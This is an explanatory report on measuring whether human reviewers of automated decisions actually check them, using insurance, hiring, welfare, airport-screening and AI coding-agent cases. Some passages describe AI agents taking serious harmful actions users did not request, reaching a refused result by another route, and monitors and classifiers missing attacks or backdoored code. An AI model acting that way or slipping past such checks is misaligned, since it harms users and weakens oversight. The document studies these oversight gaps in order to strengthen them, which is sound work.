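A reviewer can't properly check a file faster than she can read it, so the file's length sets a minimum review time. Suppose a reviewer in the invented office has to read 600 words to find out whether a recommendation is wrong. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, this takes two and a half minutes, so the week's 1,000 files take nearly 42 hours. If the log records that she spent ten hours on them, she can have read at most 240. Unless she can tell which files are more likely to contain errors, she should expect to catch at most 24% of the errors by reading.

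To be fair to the reviewer, the auditor should base the minimum reading time on a fast reader and count only the words needed to find a reason to refuse, since experienced people skip the boilerplate. She should also watch how the office works before she trusts the timestamps. Someone who reads 50 files on paper and then approves them all on screen will seem to have spent a second on each. The timestamps can also overstate reading time, for example when someone opens a file and leaves the desk for an hour. The method is little use for very short items. A programmer who approves a ten-word command in three seconds may well have read it, because reading it takes only two or three seconds.

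Ghanem's indicators also include the time a reviewer has for each decision, which should exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If the invented office employs one reviewer for 40 hours a week, it fails this test before any review begins, because reviewing the files takes 42 hours.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, the software recommends refusing payment and one of the company's doctors signs a denial. A doctor who overrode the software would therefore be approving payment.

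In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

The average depends on how Cigna measured the time, but the number of denials alone suggests that doctors spent little time on each claim. According to the same documents, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim. That is too little time to read a medical record, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see the records. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PxDx, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended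 the process as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public statement, it says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of PxDx claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match. The company adds that patients have already been treated by the time of the review, and that their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. In its answer to a lawsuit over the denials, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

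The 94% is consistent with the 300,000, because the doctors play no part in the claims the software pays. Maya Miller, one of the ProPublica reporters, told PBS that the story was about the batch the system denied. To judge whether the doctors made a difference, an auditor would need to know how many of the mismatched claims the doctors decided to pay, which Cigna's statement does not say.

None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. If the software is good, a doctor can skip every check and still sign mostly correct denials. A low number of appeals wouldn't show that the denials were right either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. He lost his first appeal and won only when an outside doctor looked at his records, seven months after the test.

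Approvals can be brief even when lives depend on them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) mentions documented cases in which officers spent as little as twenty seconds approving the output of AI targeting systems, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic.

### Averages that hide unread cases

A reviewer may check some items properly and approve others without properly checking them, and an average over all the items will hide the difference. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found this pattern among recruiters. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026). Many of the recruitment tools give each applicant a suitability score. Most employers told the regulator that these scores only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review them and select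 candidates manually.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and that employers could not consistently show how they guarded against this. In the regulator's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts her rejections of the reds as fully automated decisions, even though she clicked on each one. It says it "frequently" saw evidence of such neglect but gives no count, so the findings don't show what share of employers have the problem.

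Suppose such a manager has 20 green candidates and 80 red ones. She spends five minutes on each green and rejects eight of them, then spends three seconds on each red and rejects them all. Her log shows an override rate of 8% and an average of about a minute per candidate, which looks respectable. If the auditor splits the log by colour, the override rate is 40% for the greens and zero for the reds. The auditor should start from the tool's complete list of candidates, because those whose files the manager never opened may not appear in the log.

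Splitting the log by reviewer is useful if the office hands out cases at random, because everyone then faces about the same share of errors. If reviewers tend to refuse 5% of their cases and each handles 1,000, about 95% of them will have between 36 and 64 refusals, with the variation due to chance. If one reviewer refuses ten and another 120, they are almost certainly not applying the same standard, though the log can't show which of them is more accurate. Similar rates are less informative, since reviewers who approve everything also have the same refusal rate.

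Refusal rates can be compared across the hours of a shift in the same way. Suppose that refusals regularly fall from 6% in the first hour to 1% in the last. If the cases arrive in random order, the fall reflects a change in the reviewer rather than in the cases. If she saves the easy cases for the end of the day, the fall may be sensible.

### Influence that the override rate misses

Override rates can also make reviewers look less influential than they are. Counsellors at Poland's job centres changed the profiling algorithm's category in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. If 5% of the categories were wrong, these changes could have corrected up to about 12% of the errors.

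The low rate did not show that staff trusted the algorithm. To change a category, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Counsellors also knew they could change the result, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

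But the counsellors also influenced results in a way the override log didn't record. The algorithm used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from existing records, and the counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. She asked open questions and matched the replies to a list of answers that the unemployed person never saw. The list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" if the person's main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. A counsellor could determine the result through the answers she entered, and the log would show that she had accepted the algorithm's recommendation.

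This influence does not mean that the counsellors checked carefully. In December 2014 the interviews took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 answers, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors never asked some of the questions directly. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. The ministry's training manual allowed counsellors to change a category if a person's attitude didn't fit the answers. After the constitutional court ruled against the system, the government moved to abolish it by December 2019.

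### Reasons and opened fields

An office that asks for reasons only when a reviewer refuses, as the Polish system did, makes approving easier than refusing. It also has no recorded reasons for approvals, the decisions an auditor most needs to understand. Asking for reasons every time helps only if reviewers write them. If 400 approvals carry the same sentence, the reviewer probably pasted it in. A note such as "Payslip is from March but the claim is for May" is much better evidence that the reviewer checked the case, provided that the machine's summary didn't already point out the mismatch.

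A record of which fields a reviewer opened can narrow down what she could have caught. If she can recognise a forged payslip only by opening it, and she opened the payslip in 30 of 1,000 cases, she can't have spotted a forgery in the other 970. The auditor should check what the program logs as opened, because some programs load the whole file onto one long page and log every field as opened, even if the reviewer never scrolls down.

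Ghanem recommends recording the reviewer's own judgment before she sees the machine's, a record few offices will already have. An auditor can then count how often the two disagree and how often the reviewer switches to the machine's answer. This record distinguishes a reviewer who reached the same answer independently from one who merely deferred to the machine, which an ordinary approval log cannot do.

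### Why an override quota spoils the measure

If a manager responds to suspiciously low override rates by setting a minimum, accurate reviewers may have to refuse correct recommendations, and the rate becomes useless as evidence. Suppose the invented office requires each reviewer to refuse at least 5% of recommendations, or 50 of the 1,000 they handle each week. The random reviewer already meets this target without reading anything. The perfect reviewer also meets it until the program improves and only 2% of its recommendations are wrong. She then has to refuse at least 30 correct recommendations every week to reach 50. A reviewer who approved everything used to stand out at 0%, but under the quota he refuses 50 files at random and looks like everyone else.

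Other targets also distort the log. A limit on overrides hides disagreement, much as pressure from managers did in Poland. A minimum time per file encourages reviewers to leave files open while they do something else, and rewards for speed encourage them to stop reading. ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, though Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims.

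An override rate is more useful as a reason to look closer. If it falls well below the machine's measured error rate, the office can have someone re-decide a sample of the approvals. If it suddenly rises, the office can do the same with a sample of the refusals. Reviewers should know that nobody will judge them on the rate, so they have no reason to refuse a file just to improve their figures.

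## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An approval log doesn't record which items were wrong, so an auditor needs someone to re-decide a sample of the cases to calculate the reviewer's catch rate. That works when one recommendation in 20 is wrong, but not when errors are rare. If one in 10,000 of a programming agent's commands is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none, in which case the auditor can't tell whether the reviewer would have caught one.

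A tester who plants errors knows where they are, so she only has to count how many the reviewer catches. She doesn't need to know how often the machine is wrong, and she can test a reviewer who has never had reason to refuse a decision. But the result holds only for the kinds of error she planted and the conditions in which she planted them, so most of the work is making both realistic.

### Setting up the test

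Planted errors should be ones that would do real harm if approved and that a competent reviewer could find with the material she has. In the invented benefits office, an income figure from the wrong year that would halve a family's payment is a better test than a misspelt street name. Successful appeals and complaints are a good source of errors to plant because they contain mistakes the machine has made. A qualified colleague should try to find each planted error beforehand to confirm that it is possible.

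The tester also needs to plant several kinds of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had language models, not people, review them. The models caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds, such as figures with transposed digits. A tester who planted only the easiest kind would have greatly overestimated the reviewers.

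Every planted error has to be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. The benefits office can invent a claimant and set the payment system to drop that claimant's file whatever the reviewer decides. The tester should try this with one file before relying on it. She should also block the side effects of a refusal, because a conscientious reviewer may report suspected fraud to the police, or the reviewer's correction may end up in the program's training data.

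A plant should have the same layout, length and confident machine recommendation as the files around it. Plants should also be about as rare as real errors, where practical. Ten plants a week among the office's 1,000 files raise the share of wrong files only from 5% to about 6%. But if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, planting a dangerous command in every hundred makes them about a hundred times as common, and people search differently when they expect to find something.

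Reviewers may know that some files contain planted errors, but not when those files will come. The tester should choose the times at random and include the last hour of the shift. Whoever hands out the files shouldn't know which ones contain planted errors either.

A refusal counts as a catch only if the reviewer gives the right reason. Someone who rejects the planted file because a signature is missing has not noticed the wrong income. The tester should also count refusals of correct files, since a reviewer who refuses everything will refuse every planted file.

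The refusal must also come in time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends comparing the time it takes to raise an alert and stop an agent with the shortest time in which the agent could do harm. If the harm would have come first, the tester should score the planted error as missed.

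It also helps to record whether the reviewer opened the document that contained the error. Lijo's language models corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which the models had not looked, so clearer documents would not have helped.

Afterwards the tester shows the reviewer the error, confirms that it did no harm, and asks what she noticed. Some misses will turn out to be faults in the planted error, for example if the reviewer knew of a rule that made an odd-looking figure correct.

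### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that automatic review would become Claude Code's default, it published an experiment in which it had planted one dangerous command per participant. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

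Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier, the AI model that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including all but six of those that people had refused. People who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed the same, according to Anthropic.

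The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But it may also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was plainly dangerous, while real attacks can look routine. *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026) gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some "model files" before it runs the tests. The command runs a second package that steals data, but it looks like ordinary setup, so a programmer could read the whole prompt and still approve it.

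Each person received only one plant, so nobody could learn to expect them, but the result describes only the group. Perhaps one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone read about one prompt in seven. Several plants per person would distinguish these cases. This would be useful to a company because in the first case it could give the dangerous approvals to the careful people.

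The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people stop reading as the prompts accumulate. But Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also does not report how many people were in each group. If the 5% came from 100 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Airport data make a real decline more believable. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which baggage screeners with a high workload began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate.

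Anthropic also had a product to justify. It does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier refused during the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone doesn't show that this one can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The low human figure is harder to dismiss, because even if people were three times as careful on their own machines, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier would have let through the other 11%.

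### Fake weapons in real suitcases

Airports tested screeners with planted errors long before AI agents existed. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for between 1% and 4% of bags. The planted threat is only an image, so it can't hurt anyone. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and within seconds the system shows her whether it was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

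Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who found more fake threats also found more real ones. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

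The scores exaggerated how much the screeners would catch. On average, they found the real items in 79% of covert tests, but they detected the fakes more often. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projected images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. Planted errors may therefore be better for comparing reviewers or time periods than for estimating how many real errors reviewers miss.

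The airport kept two image libraries of about 1,000 fakes each and replaced at least 10% of them every year. Scores still rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images; either explanation fits the data. The rise also made the test less informative, because once most people score above 90%, it is hard to tell from the scores who is best. Comparing screeners with modest reliability took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

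### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well below 1% of images contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

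Searchers may miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They conclude that mind wandering explains most misses of the rarer targets.

If half the files in a test contain errors, the reviewer will be more alert during the test than on a normal day. Even a modest number of planted errors can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among letter Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

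In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. A later experiment suggests that the improvement came mainly from the impression that targets were common, not from the feedback. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading a benefits claim, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, an office that plants only wrong incomes could end up with reviewers who are better at spotting those but no better at spotting forged payslips.

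Searching more can also produce more false alarms. When Wolfe's group inserted bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, people found more of the rare targets but also reported more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues found no such increase in false alarms. An office that starts planting errors should therefore check whether its reviewers have begun to refuse correct files more often.

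### Mystery shopping and end-to-end tests

*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends "mystery shopping" exercises, a version of the same test. It lists them among "options to consider" rather than among the ways to meet its expectations, which include keeping a log of overrides with reasons and giving reviewers manageable caseloads.

The regulator describes the exercises as ones "where deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is unclear, but both possible readings describe tests worth doing. The regulator may mean that the tester supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI, which is an ordinary planted error. Taken literally, the misleading information comes after the reviewer has disagreed. She refuses a planted recommendation, the screen shows a confident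 but false justification for it, and the tester sees whether she gives way.

American clinical laboratories already have to take tests like these. Pistillo and colleagues note that the laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. They want AI companies to do something similar with their internal agents. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report how many got past both its automatic monitors and its human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions and count how many of them people overrode. As of November 2026, no AI company had published a test of the staff who review what its monitors flag; Anthropic's experiment tested hired users instead.

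An end-to-end test like this can produce a very different result from a test of the reviewers alone. Suppose monitors pass 60% of the planted flaws on to people, who catch 90% of what they see. The reviewers would score 90% on their own test, but the company catches only 54% of the flaws. For each flaw that gets through, the tester should therefore record whether the monitors or the reviewers missed it.

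Such a test can also be slow. Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. If two of the 50 were planted, collecting 100 results would take nearly a year. The company could plant more, but its reviewers would soon expect them.

### How many plants a test needs

If reviewers catch a share p of n plants, the usual 95% interval for their true catch rate is approximately

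p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Anthropic's 143 catches in 1,053 tries, the interval is 13.6% plus or minus 2.1 points, or about 11.5% to 15.7%. Chance therefore explains very little of the gap between the testers and the classifier. The interval doesn't address other doubts about the experiment, such as the lack of anything at stake. It also assumes the results are independent, which is reasonable for 1,053 people with one plant each. It would be far too narrow for ten people with about 105 plants each, because the results would depend heavily on which ten took part.

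The formula fails when a reviewer catches nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width. The limit used earlier for a run of blocked payments without a failure also applies here, and it shows that a reviewer who catches none of 20 plants could have a true catch rate of up to about 14%. Someone who catches half of all errors would miss 20 in a row about once in a million tests, so the result rules out a good reviewer. It is not quite enough to rule out someone as good as Anthropic's average tester, who would catch none of 20 about 5% of the time.

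| Result | Catch rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Up to 45% |
| 0 of 20 | Up to 14% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 143 of 1,053 | 11.5% to 15.7% |

A small test is enough to tell a fairly good reviewer from a nearly useless one. Suppose the tester plants 13 errors and passes anyone who catches at least four. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors will pass about 3% of the time, and one who catches 50% will fail about 5% of the time. No smaller test keeps both risks below 5%. Telling a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 40% with the same confidence takes roughly 270 planted errors.

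Ranking a whole staff also takes many plants, because most people's catch rates are closer together than 10% and 50%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. They consider this enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Offices whose reviewers differ more would need fewer plants.

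### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are, because people who suspect a test try harder. Pistillo and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, and the airport results support it. The problem matters most when scores are high. A reviewer who misses most of the planted errors in her normal work is unlikely to do better on real ones, but a reviewer who catches 90% of the planted errors may catch a smaller share of the real ones.

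The tester can estimate the exaggeration if she has some of the machine's real errors. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on planted ones. If a reviewer misses 40% of the machine's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, so the real miss rate is twice what the planted errors indicate. A ratio above 1 may also mean that the machine's mistakes are persuasive in ways that the tester's invented ones are not. In that case, the tester should plant the machine's old mistakes instead of making up her own.

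Reviewers may also learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. Some airport screeners recognise projected threat images because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners rated about a third of a sample of these images as unrealistic. Worse, a screener who suspects a bag and learns that it contains no projected threat may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

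This is a good reason to make better plants and replace them often. Ghanem advises keeping test items secret and rotating them. Airports also send people through security with real prohibited items, which don't share the flaws of the projected images. An office can similarly ask an outsider to submit a false claim through the normal channel. If reviewers can't tell plants from real errors, they have to look for errors in general to find the plants.

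Staff may also object that tricking them is unfair, particularly if their jobs depend on the result. The office can avoid most of the deception by telling everyone in advance that it plants errors, what a low score can lead to, and that each person will see her own results. The airport screeners knew about their tests, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low.

Punishing reviewers for a few misses would be unfair even if they had agreed to the test. Suppose 30 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 50%, and each gets 20 planted errors. There is an 83% chance that at least one of them will catch six or fewer. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would probably be punishing someone for bad luck.

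The office should start with the combined result for all its reviewers. If nearly everyone misses the same planted errors, the likely cause is the caseload, the screen or the training, and replacing individuals won't help. The test can also protect staff. A reviewer who has to sign 1,000 files in a 40-hour week may get the blame for every error, and a low catch rate across the office would support her claim that nobody could do the job properly.

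## Estimating how much reviewers change outcomes

A reviewer can have a high catch rate and still change few outcomes, because the machine is rarely wrong or another safeguard would have caught the same errors. She can also make outcomes worse by introducing more errors than she corrects. An auditor has to ask three separate questions to find out what the human step contributes.

| Question | What the auditor compares |
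|---|---|
| How often does the reviewer change the decision? | The final decisions, with those the process would have produced without her |
| Are her changes improvements? | Both sets of decisions, with the right answers |
| What does she add to the other safeguards? | The errors that get past every safeguard, with the errors that get past every safeguard except her |

### Changes for better and for worse

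If the machine's recommendation would have taken effect without review, the override rate shows how often the reviewer changes the decision. To find out whether she improves it, the auditor subtracts her wrong refusals from her right ones instead of adding them together. With e again as the machine's error rate, h as her catch rate and f as the share of correct recommendations she refuses, the share of wrong decisions falls by

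e·h − (1 − e)·f

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, she helps only if more than half of her overrides are right.

Conscientious people can fail this test. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, had 30 students play quality inspectors. Each student looked at a rectangle and judged whether it came from a batch of good items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed the opinion of an automatic aid. The batches overlapped so much that a student working alone could be right only about 69% of the time. Every student worked with two aids, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%. The average responses in the paper imply roughly these results:

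| Per 1,000 items | Good aid | Weak aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's answers that the student changed | 150 | 290 |
| Changes that corrected an error | 45 | 145 |
| Changes that introduced an error | 105 | 145 |
| Right answers from the aid alone | 870 | 690 |
| Right answers from aid and student together | 810 | 690 |

With the good aid, the students would have done better if they had copied the light every time. The experiment deducted more points for passing a defective item than for scrapping a good one, but the students did worse than the aid under that scoring too. With the weak aid, they changed more than a quarter of the answers and did about as well as the aid alone. An auditor who saw only the override rates would have concluded that these reviewers were exercising independent judgment, and would have missed that their changes didn't improve the results.

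### Trials in which some cases skip review

The machine's original recommendation isn't always a good guide to what would have happened without the reviewer. A programming agent may respond to a refusal by reaching the same result another way. A reviewer may also shape the recommendation before the machine makes it, as Poland's job counsellors did when they chose which answers to enter. In these situations, the auditor can randomly select some cases to skip human review and compare their results with those of the reviewed cases.

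A test that skips review must not expose anyone to the machine's errors. The hypothetical benefits office could let the machine decide a random tenth of its claims, then count the errors and have a separate checker correct them before sending the decision letters. A software company could run an agent without approvals on a copy of a project.

Another random group of cases can go to qualified people who decide without seeing the machine's recommendation. If they disagree with the machine in 10% of cases, while reviewers who see its recommendation override it in only 1%, the recommendation is evidently changing people's decisions. Whether that is good depends on who was right when the unaided people and the machine disagreed, so someone still has to establish the right answers in those cases.

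Small improvements take many cases to detect. The office needs about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%, and about 6,700 in each group for a fall from 5% to 4%.

A trial like this doesn't measure deterrence, because staff who don't know which claims will skip review will prepare them all with the same care. To measure it, the office would have to announce in advance that some teams would go without review for a month, then compare their claims with those from other teams.

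Without random assignment, the groups being compared may differ in more than how their actions were reviewed. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. The comparison is some evidence for auto mode, but it can't show how much of the gap came from the approvals.

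### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a single number for a person's share in determining outcomes, which they call causal responsibility. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If the machine makes a recommendation Y and the person then settles the outcome Z, the measure is

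responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the recommendation is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The general version of the formula uses everything the machine has observed and calculated, not only its recommendation. A score of 0 means that the outcome can be predicted with certainty from the machine's information, and a score of 1 means that the information doesn't help predict it at all.

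Suppose a machine recommends yes and no equally often, and 5% of each are wrong. Someone who approves everything scores 0, because the recommendation always becomes the outcome. A perfect corrector reverses 5% of the recommendations. Half of her final decisions are still yes, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and her score is

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

A reviewer who reverses 5% of each kind at random also scores 0.29, because the calculation doesn't use the right answers. The score therefore measures a reviewer's influence, not the quality of their decisions. Each reviewer changed only 5% of the cases, so a score of 0.29 doesn't mean that either decided 29% of them.

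The score measures the part of the outcome that the machine's information doesn't predict, so it can also mislead about a reviewer's influence. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would change every outcome but score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her answer. A reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. The simple formula also works poorly for permission prompts. An agent in effect recommends "run this" every time, so Y never varies and a user who refuses one command in a thousand scores 1. An auditor who uses the formula should report the override rate and catch rate beside the score.

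Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that distinguishes targets from other objects and needs a human operator. They rated the machine and the operator by how well each could make that distinction. The operator's score was below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. When both were equally good, the operator scored 40% to 60%, and when both were equally poor, 60% to 80%, because an operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

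The operator's score also depended on what the designers wanted. If the designers care mostly about hitting every target and the operator cares mostly about sparing civilians, the operator should rely less on the machine, even if it is three times as good as the operator at telling targets from civilians. In the model, a large difference in priorities raised the operator's score from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Requiring the operator to approve each shot gave the same score as letting the operator veto it, because the model ignores time. In practice, an operator who has two seconds to object may have much less influence than one who must approve the shot before the machine can fire.

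These results assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and has an independent source of information. The measure itself assumes stable behaviour, with no learning or fatigue. Reviewers who refuse less often as prompts accumulate break that assumption, so an auditor should calculate the score separately for different parts of a shift.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students with the same rectangle task and found that their behavior partly matched it. The students relied less on a weak aid than on a good one, as predicted. But the model predicted that students who were poor at the task would score 12% with the good aid, and they scored 46%. They overrated their own ability and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Students who were as accurate as the good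 aid scored 60% with it, and together they did better than the aid alone. The higher score went with the better result here only because these students' own judgments added information to the aid's.

### What a reviewer adds to a classifier

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands allows the third comparison because both a tester and the classifier judged every command. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers can be calculated from the totals.

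| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

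If the testers had been as likely to refuse the 116 commands the classifier missed as any other command, they would have caught about 16 of them. They caught fewer, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. When safeguards tend to miss the same cases, they will catch fewer cases between them than an auditor would expect from their separate catch rates.

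The 5% estimate is based on six catches out of 116, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The range would be wider if the 116 were repeats of a few commands.

The figure may also be much too low for experts, who can know things the classifier doesn't. For example, an engineer may know that a folder called "old" in her project holds the only copy of a customer's records. Missing context seems to explain some of the classifier's errors. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

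Reviewers and the classifier may overlap less or more in the other kinds of error they catch. The experiment used plainly dangerous commands, which the classifier is meant to detect. A person might be better at noticing that a safe command does something she didn't want.

The table also can't show how people behave when they know a classifier has already checked a command. They may read less carefully because they trust the classifier, or more carefully because they see ten prompts a day instead of hundreds. A company that plans to use both safeguards should therefore test them together.

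### Influence and blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame the human operator closest to it, regardless of how much that person could have changed. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and accountability, calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

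*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where an operator presses a button to flush a milk tank with detergent when a sensor reports that the tank is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty, so roughly one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,000 shekels on average, while climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. Even an operator who suspects a false alert should flush the tank, because it will be empty 99.8% of the time. The alert therefore determines the outcome, and the operator's responsibility score is zero.

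The researchers asked five employees about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator climbed up to check the alert and found it was correct, but three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

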